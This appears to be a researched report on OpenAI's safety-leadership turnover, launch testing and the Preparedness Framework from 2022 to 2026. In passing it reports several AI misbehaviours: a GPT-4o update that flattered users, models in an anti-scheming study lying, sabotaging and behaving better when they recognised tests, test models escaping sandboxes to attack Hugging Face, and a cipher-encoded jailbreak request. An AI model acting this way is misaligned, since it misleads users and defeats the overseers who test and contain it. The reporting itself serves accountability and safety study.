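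The second version also lets OpenAI weaken its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with these conditions, an executive who wants to launch can cite a competitor's release as a reason to weaken safeguards, an argument that wasn't available in 2023.

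By April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the SAG for two months. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that she decided which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI did not name the other members in the new Framework, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them are also responsible for shipping a product.

### The board's own committee

OpenAI's directors set up the SSC on May 28, 2024, two weeks after the leaders of Superalignment left. The headline of *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presents the committee as a replacement for the safety team the company had just dismantled. Altman was one of the directors on the committee and also made the launch decisions under the Framework, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

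Altman left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). OpenAI would not tell Obsolete why. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had recently joined the board, became the chair. The SSC can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which on paper is more power than any other safety body at the company has had.

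Five employees had also sat on the original committee: Mądry, Weng, John Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The first three, whose main job was the safety of the models, all left or changed jobs within six months of their appointment. OpenAI moved Mądry to other work in July 2024, Schulman left in August and Weng in November. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only Knight, who protects the company's systems, and Pachocki, who directs its research, still had the same or similar jobs.

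This count slightly overstates the loss, because the September change made the SSC a committee of directors, so the employees would have lost their seats anyway. Removing Weng from the committee had a clear benefit, since she no longer helped oversee her own teams. But a head of Safety Systems who sat on the committee could tell the directors directly that a model was not ready. Under the new arrangement, the company leaders who brief the committee on the safety tests also decide whether to launch.

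So some of the power to delay or stop a launch passed to a committee more independent of Altman than any before it. It is hard to know whether the committee uses that power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, he declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. Mądry and Weng also had influence from being present when decisions were made. OpenAI could not write that influence into a Framework, and there is little sign that their successors inherited it.

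### GPT-4o, May 2024

The first major launch under the December 2023 rules was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024, before the SSC existed. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the launch date and that the staff testing for catastrophic capabilities had to complete their work in about a week. Windows Central covered the report under the headline *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

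A member of the Preparedness team told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was tight and the team was rethinking how it worked. OpenAI's spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff and denied that the company had cut corners.

Both statements may be true, but they still describe a process that happened out of order. Under the Framework, the Preparedness team tests a model, the SAG advises and the executives then decide. Here the executives chose a date before the team had any results. The team could still have reported a dangerous model, and the SAG could still have recommended a delay. But a week left no time to repeat a borderline test or build a new safeguard, so an objection would have been useful only if it was strong enough to cancel an event. The Framework set no minimum testing time, so the short schedule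 was hard to challenge as a breach of the rules.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google's developer conference, so staff had only nine days to test its safety. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. The early results indicated that the model was safe enough. According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

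In the system card, published in August, OpenAI graded GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium, only just above low. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model with a medium grade. If the Journal's "standard" was the line between low and medium, the launch broke no rule, but the team learned something afterwards that it should have known before. If the standard was instead the line between medium and high, OpenAI released a model that its own rules prohibited and then published a lower grade. The first reading fits the published card better. In the second Framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks that go through the SAG.

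The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have rushed either because it was taking reckless risks for commercial success or because its managers thought worries about current models were exaggerated. Another possibility is that they expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, since it was not a great leap in reasoning over GPT-4. But a company that skimps on tests for that reason may keep doing so when a more dangerous model comes along.

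The Journal also reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed products, including search and voice features, because she thought they were not ready. She is the clearest example from those years of a named person delaying launches at OpenAI. She was chief technology officer, had no safety title, and left that September.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people who knew about the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days, for both its own staff and outside groups. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

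Heidecke, who by then ran Safety Systems, told the paper that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company attributed much of the reduction to automated tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and doubted that it was fair to say testing had been reduced.

OpenAI gave a fuller defence in the second Framework, published within a week of the report. It said it was releasing better models more often, partly because new reasoning methods could improve a model with less training. It would therefore run automated tests on every model covered by the rules, and reserve slower studies, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials, for cases where the SAG asked for them.

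This is reasonable for a small update to a model that staff already know well. Automated tests also don't slow down when staff are tired. But they can find only what their designers thought to look for, and the danger the GPT-4 tester described took people two months to notice. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that any one-time test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that users may later get more out of it. Shorter testing leaves more of those capabilities to be discovered after release.

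Shorter tests also shift power within the chain. The SAG can ask for a deeper study, but if the launch is on Thursday, requesting a month-long study means requesting a month's delay. Under the old timetable, the same request might not have delayed the launch at all.

### The update that flattered its users

Ten days after OpenAI published the second Framework, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT fawn over its users. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, on April 28, 2025.

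That May, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It went with the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem came from training, where OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs up. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened the one that had been keeping flattery in check. The trial users judged the model by much the same standard, so their approval was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

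None of the new safety procedures would have helped with the update that made ChatGPT more agreeable. The Framework covers an update only if it might plausibly give a model one of the listed dangerous capabilities. This one would not, so the SAG had no obvious reason to review it. Most of what Willner and Weng had worked on, such as hateful content or advice about self-harm, also falls outside the Framework unless the harm is catastrophic. OpenAI had published no chain of approval for everyday harms, and how much a tester's doubts counted depended on who heard them.

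OpenAI promised to start treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them exactly, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. That would give testers roughly the standing that a respected head of safety might have given them informally.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Before Heidecke left, a reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Glaese reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jain, Heidecke's interim replacement, reported to Glaese.

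Chen argued for the change in a memo that Zeff obtained. He wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. In a statement, he said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The flattery episode supports him. The thumbs-up reward had already shaped that update by the time the expert testers saw it, so they could realistically only recommend discarding the work. A safety researcher who was present when the training team chose the reward could have objected while changing it would have taken almost no effort. Problems are generally easier to fix before anyone has announced a launch date.

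Unnamed critics cited by TNW answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the newsletter writer aidatumpoint considered the new structure more important than the number of safety leaders who had left, and highlighted Chen's sentence about faster releases. Chen cited the pace as a reason for closer coordination, but it could also be a reason to want someone outside the research division who is willing to slow releases.

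The GPT-4o launch supports the critics' argument. The staff had early access to the model but not enough time. A safety chief who wants more time needs to be able to ask someone who isn't judged on the launch date. Since the reorganisation, Jain takes such a request to an executive who is also responsible for research, and then to one who runs all of it. If Glaese decides that the research is worth the risk, the SAG and the directors might never learn that Jain disagreed. Before the reorganisation, a dispute between the heads of research and safety would at least have been between two people with some rank.

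However, OpenAI's safety work may not have had much independence to lose. TNW counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee also remained, as far as is known, and the Preparedness Framework still required reports on the most dangerous capabilities.

In July, Agarwal, Heidecke and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, left too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. It is unclear whether Agarwal was still chairing the SAG, since her first one-year term would have ended that winter. By August, nobody who had led Safety Systems, Preparedness or trust and safety in 2023 or 2024 was still doing so.

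### Astra held back, twice

The authority to delay or stop a launch apparently did not simply leave with these people. On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests on the model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a critical grade for hacking. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI then slowed Astra's development. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored everything it did as an agent. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet these conditions. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

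The second Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that grade. Halting only the work that falls short of new controls is milder, but arguably fits the wording if those controls were the missing safeguards. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

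The public accounts do not make clear who made the decision. The SAG may have recommended the slowdown, or the executives may have acted first and asked for advice later. Either way, a grade that Mądry's team had defined in 2023 led the company to hold back its main product two years after he stopped running the team. This is good evidence that some of the authority to delay a launch had shifted to the rules.

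It is weaker evidence about how the rules work under ordinary pressure. The attack on Hugging Face, one of at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments, had happened only weeks before. Releasing a model that was better at hacking so soon afterwards, and shortly before a share sale, would also have been commercially reckless. The staff also had a clear threshold and strong results to point to, unlike the people who had found GPT-4o's flattery slightly off.

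A second delay was more ordinary. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The phrase suggests a narrow failure that an impatient executive could easily have waved through. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) attributes the explanation to Jain, then head of Safety Systems, less than three months after the reorganisation that was supposed to have weakened her post. This doesn't show that she made the decision, but it does show that OpenAI was willing to have its safety chief explain it.

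Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the delay as part of a wider industry push to slow work on more autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. Altman was also calling for a slowdown, so he and Jain may have agreed. No public case has yet tested whether a safety chief could delay a launch against Altman's wishes.

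David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, called the company's culture "broken" in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He argued that AI developers needed safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

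## What carried on and what was lost when the leaders changed

Seven people led trust and safety, Preparedness or Safety Systems at OpenAI between early 2022 and late 2026.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Dave Willner | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | Murati ran the team; OpenAI named no successor |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | No gap |
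| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (with Weng until November 2024) | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 | Vacant for about 10 months |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | July 2026, reportedly | 6 | No known head |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | March to August 2023 | November 2024 | 15 to 20 | A gap of six weeks at most |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | November or December 2024 | July 2026 | 18 to 20 | No gap |
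| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain (interim at first) | July 2026 | Still there in late September 2026 | – | – |

*OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang) gives a firm start date for Scandinaro. The end date is less certain because it depends on a disputed Financial Times story, which Constantin (2026) covered in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### How long the leaders lasted

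The three heads of Preparedness (Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro) served under eight months on average, while Willner, Weng and Heidecke averaged almost 18. The average for all six completed terms is about 13 months, but no single term was close to that length. Mądry, Candela and, reportedly, Scandinaro moved to other work inside OpenAI, and the other three left the company.

Six terms are too few to support firm conclusions. The three shortest were all at Preparedness, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the post made no difference to how long people stayed, and anyone who searches six numbers for a pattern will probably find one. The terms are also not independent, because the upheaval of July 2026 ended Heidecke's and apparently Scandinaro's. Treated as a random sample, the six terms are compatible with a true average of about 7 to 19 months. The average leaves out Jain, whose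 term has not ended.

Gizmodo compared safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. It is harder to say whether OpenAI is unusual, because nobody seems to have published comparable average tenures for other AI companies. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the head of Preparedness is its responsible scaling officer, who oversees its rules on dangerous capabilities. Sam McCandlish did that job for about a year before Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024, but both are co-founders, so Anthropic kept McCandlish's knowledge. Tenures have varied widely at social media companies. At Twitter, Del Harvey led trust and safety for about 13 years, and Ella Irwin lasted about seven months under Elon Musk.

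The vacancies may matter more than the average. Preparedness had no dedicated head for about 14 of its first 37 months, if the Financial Times was right about July. Rogelberg found the job still open at the end of December 2025, nine months after Candela left it. Scandinaro, the next head, apparently held the job for about six months. When he took it, he wrote that there was a lot of work to do and "not much time to do it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

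### Who else left, and who stayed

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024, the same month as Weng, though nothing suggests that he left because she did. He had worked on safety there for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities. When he announced his exit the following January, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

Andrea Vallone's exit probably did more damage to continuity. She had worked under Willner, and then with Weng and Heidecke on rule-based rewards. By 2025 she was leading research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress. She is the clearest known link between Willner's team and the safety work of 2025, and had worked at OpenAI through two changes of leader. She left about a year after Miles Brundage, according to Gizmodo, and then joined Anthropic. In December 2025, shortly after she left, Altman listed mental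 health among the problems for the new head of Preparedness, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July 2026 after about six years. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair rotated every year to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. But rotation preserves knowledge only if the former chair can still be consulted. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left soon afterwards, after less than a year.

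One Axios source described the wider wave of executive exits that summer as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source may not have had the safety staff in mind, since the wave included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Still, turnover can be an improvement, and outsiders cannot tell from the number of departures how good the people were at their jobs.

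Several people stayed at OpenAI. Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese, who took charge of safety in July 2026, had both worked on safety training with Weng's former colleagues in 2024. Mądry and Candela stayed after leaving Preparedness, so for a time their successors could ask them questions.

Safety Systems had more than 80 people when Weng left, and no public figures show whether it grew or shrank afterward. Kokotajlo's 2024 count of AGI safety staff covered a different group. Losing that group may still have affected Weng's team indirectly. Fortune noted that some of the best ways of controlling today's chatbots came from researchers who were thinking about AGI.

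### Deliberative alignment

Five weeks after Weng's last day, OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes a new way to train models on its content policies. The method applies to reasoning models such as o1, which write out their reasoning in a private chain of thought before they answer.

Rule-based rewards trained the chatbot to give the kinds of answer that scored well, without showing it the rules. Guan and colleagues wanted to teach the model the rules so that it could apply them to each case.

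The researchers began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it requests, many of them harmful or borderline, together with the relevant policy text, and asked it to reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, the reasoning that cited the policy, and the answers, so that it had to learn to recall the policy.

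The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model answered more requests, and a judge model with access to the policy rewarded the better answers. The researchers hid the chain of thought from the judge at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good while doing something else. Nobody had to write or rate model answers by hand for this training.

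In one of the paper's examples, a user who runs an adult website asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells the model to answer in the same cipher. In its reasoning, the model decodes the text, recognises that the user wants to evade law enforcement, reviews the policy on illicit behaviour and decides to refuse. An older model might have focused on the cipher and missed the problem.

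The main result was that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The 2024 work on rule-based rewards concerned the same trade-off. The training also carried over to coded requests and other languages when the researchers left such examples out of the safety data. Using only one of the two training stages gave weaker results. Extra thinking time helped against difficult jailbreaks but made little difference on easier tests.

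The paper continues earlier work. It was written by a group that included Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel, Vallone and Heidecke, who had all worked on rule-based rewards; Eric Wallace, the first author of the instruction hierarchy paper; and Jain and Glaese. It kept the use of a written policy and an AI judge, and the aim of avoiding needless refusals. The model now reads the rules itself, which would have been of little use to earlier chatbots because they didn't reason before answering.

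But the paper is weak evidence of how the team managed without Weng. OpenAI released a preview of o1 while she was still in charge, so most of the research took place under her, though she is not an author.

Later work is a better test of continuity. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, applied deliberative alignment to a different problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught models to reason about a short set of rules against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly sabotaging a task. The o3 model's rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did.

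Heidecke's team also changed the approach to refusals that Weng's team had settled on. The earlier rule-based system, which Heidecke had helped to build, sorted requests into those the model should refuse and those it should answer. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", in which training evaluates the answer instead of the request and rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. For example, a chemistry question might be homework or preparation for a crime, and a general answer without operational detail may be appropriate in both cases.

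The overall approach has lasted too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still describes "defense in depth". The company now applies it during research, internal use and public release. It now keeps models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) during research and monitors them closely when its own staff use them. In Willner's time, most of the published safeguards were aimed at misuse by customers. By 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to protect other people from models it hadn't released.

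Methods probably survive a change of leader better than anything else. They exist as code, data and papers, and the researchers who stay already know how to use them. A leader's sense of when a test result looks wrong is much harder to pass on, and its loss would not show up in a paper.

### Missing and late system cards

In 2023 OpenAI called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, but less than two years later it released two products without them.

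The first was deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which OpenAI released in February 2025. At first only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use the tool. The card came out about three weeks later, when OpenAI extended access to cheaper plans. OpenAI is not reported to have given a reason for the delay. It may have regarded the earlier release as a limited trial, but paying customers had been using the tool for weeks, and OpenAI described it in the card as a frontier model.

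In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because the model "is not a frontier model". This was right in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's reasoning models were more capable, and a model that is behind them is unlikely to pose a new catastrophic risk. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, which had a card.

The reason given for not publishing a GPT-4.1 system card, that the model was not at the frontier, also applies to only part of a card's purpose. Frontier status matters a great deal for Preparedness, because the most capable model is the most likely to help someone make a weapon. It matters much less for hateful content, advice on self-harm or resistance to jailbreaks. A weaker model can easily do worse on these, for example because a change in training has made it too obedient. Willner's and Weng's teams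 dealt mostly with such everyday harms, and outsiders had no card where they could look up GPT-4.1's results on them. In May 2025 OpenAI partly met this objection by opening a public web page of safety test results, which it promised to update more often than its cards.

The change of leaders does not seem to explain the gaps, although Weng had left by then and Candela stopped running Preparedness about three weeks before GPT-4.1 came out. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card almost three months after releasing the model in May 2024, a longer delay than for deep research, and both Weng and Mądry were in their posts at the GPT-4o launch. The practice also recovered, with Astra's card published on the day of release. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports, was at OpenAI the whole time, so the company still had the person who knew how to do them.

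Other companies were doing the same. Obsolete noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available, and still had not published a safety report for it.

### A promise that disappeared

Adler was "overall happy" to see the second Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The company had dropped its promise to run safety tests on copies of a model that staff had tuned to be skilled in a dangerous area, such as biology.

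Those tests show what a determined person could get a model to do. Suppose OpenAI worries about any model that scores above 40 out of 100 on a test of laboratory skills. The ordinary model scores 30, and a copy with extra training on biology scores 50. Testing only the ordinary model would suggest that it is comfortably below the threshold, but someone who stole it could push it above 40 with a modest amount of training.

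OpenAI could reasonably reply that most of its models stay on its own computers, where outsiders can't retrain them freely, and that tuning a special copy of every model takes time. But it could have given these reasons when it made the change. Adler objected partly to OpenAI's silence about it. When a company revises a long document, it can drop a promise without anyone noticing unless a reader compares the two versions line by line.

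OpenAI still ran some tests of retrained models after it dropped its promise to do so. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two models that anyone could download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tuned the larger one for biology and hacking to find the worst case, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes. Even the tuned copies did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not graded as high risk in either area. The staff still knew how to run the tests and did so when the danger was most obvious, but OpenAI was no longer committed to running them in other cases.

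Someone had to keep track of OpenAI's promises, and under the first Framework the head of Preparedness was the most natural person to do it. The former employee who complained to Obsolete about siloed procedures could not tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its word. The quotation has no dates, so the confusion may well go back to Mądry's time or earlier, but leaving the post empty is unlikely to have reduced it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has been rewriting the Framework again since August 2026, which will give readers like Adler another pair of documents to compare.

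### David Robinson's account

Few people who have spoken publicly saw OpenAI's launches as closely as Robinson did. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he led transparency work on the safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI, and explained why in The Atlantic. So he arrived around April 2023, a few months before Willner left, and stayed until after Heidecke had gone.

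He blamed the culture more than the loss of particular leaders. He especially faulted the habit of trial and error that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which, he wrote, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". As models become more capable, the failures get bigger. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

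OpenAI had compared its layered safeguards to those of aerospace and nuclear power. Robinson wrote that in his whole time there he never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

David Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people trying to make good choices. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting, he wrote, that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies. A week later, he repeated the charge of a broken culture in an interview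 on American public radio, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was tightening security where it tests models, working more with outside evaluators, training models to complete tasks responsibly, and improving its monitoring so that staff could catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. This addresses Robinson's examples better than his argument that OpenAI fixes things after they go wrong, since most of the changes came after something had gone wrong. But OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because of its own tests, before any harm to the public, which looks more like the caution he wanted.

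Robinson is one witness, and he disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, found no reported link between his resignation and the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust over sensitive information, and they accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

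He also wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Much of that may be due to hiring rather than departures. If a company of 400 people hires until it has 4,000 and nobody leaves, each of the original 400 is in the longest-serving tenth. Growth also disrupts continuity, because most of the staff in such a company never worked under the old leaders or heard why they made their decisions.

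If Robinson is right about the culture, keeping Willner, Mądry and Weng would have changed less than their admirers might hope. All three worked within iterative deployment, and Mądry defended it in public. But Robinson's account also fits a critic's possible reply that a company's culture comes largely from its leaders, and that people who might have changed OpenAI's kept leaving after a year or so.

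### Did the departures cause any of this?

The best-documented case of rushed safety work was the week or so of testing before GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Mądry still ran Preparedness and Weng still ran Safety Systems, so their departures can't explain it. Willner had already left, but his job had been content policy and enforcement, not tests for catastrophic risk.

The known testing times also suggest this, since nearly all of the reduction between GPT-4 and o3 had happened by GPT-4o. But they cover only three models, and some reduction was reasonable under any leader because GPT-4 was a much bigger step than GPT-4o.

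Comparing the main events with who was in post at the time gives a rough check on what carried on and what was lost. These events include OpenAI's July 2025 release of ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for its user. OpenAI treated it as high risk for biology and chemistry as a precaution.

| Event | Head of Preparedness | Head of Safety Systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week, May 2024 | Mądry | Weng |
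| Deep research comes out before its card, February 2025 | Candela | Heidecke |
| GPT-4.1 comes out with no card, April 2025 | None | Heidecke |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as high risk, July 2025 | None | Heidecke |
| Models under test attack Hugging Face, mid-2026 | Scandinaro | Heidecke |
| OpenAI grades Astra critical for hacking, September 2026 | None known | Jain |

OpenAI's failures did not cluster in the vacancies, nor its cautious decisions in the terms of Mądry and Scandinaro, as we would expect if a strong head of Preparedness made the difference. OpenAI made two of its more cautious decisions when the post was empty or probably no longer existed, and had its worst known accident when somebody held it. This is a crude test, because a leader's work may help only after he leaves, as Mądry's risk grades did with Astra, and a vacancy may do damage that becomes visible a year later.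 The public also hears only about events that somebody discloses or leaks.

ChatGPT also grew over the same period, from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, by Altman's figures. Releases sped up too, as Mark Chen acknowledged in his July 2026 memo. Gizmodo conceded that the frequent reorganisations might be normal in an immature industry, and found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety to ship faster. OpenAI also faced intense competition, including from Google, whose missing report is much easier to explain by that race than by who ran Safety Systems at OpenAI.

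Willner left because his fast-growing job was taking too much of his time. The same growth may also have made the work worse, in which case departures and failures would appear together even if neither caused the other.

The most useful evidence for separating these explanations would be a dated record of every launch since 2022, showing how many days staff had for testing and how many people did it. If the departures mattered, testing time should drop soon after a leader leaves. A steady decline would point to competition or faster releases. The comparison would also need to account for the size of the model, because a small update needs less testing than GPT-4 did.

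Other companies could serve as a control group. If, hypothetically, testing time fell by 60% at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025 and by 50% at rivals whose safety leaders had all stayed, turnover could reasonably explain at most about ten percentage points of OpenAI's fall. If the rivals' testing time had hardly changed, turnover would look much more important, but so would anything else specific to OpenAI, such as its number of users.

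Testing time is only an indirect measure of authority. A more direct assessment would require the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and a record of how often executives rejected them under each leader. A long run of accepted recommendations would be ambiguous, since a weak committee might ask only for what it expected to get. Drafts would show whether staff softened their advice before sending it up. Interviews with people who worked under two successive heads, such as Vallone and Robinson, would also help.

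OpenAI is unlikely to publish such records voluntarily, but it may have to hand some of them over. In July 2026, TNW reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company and had served a subpoena that covered its internal policies.
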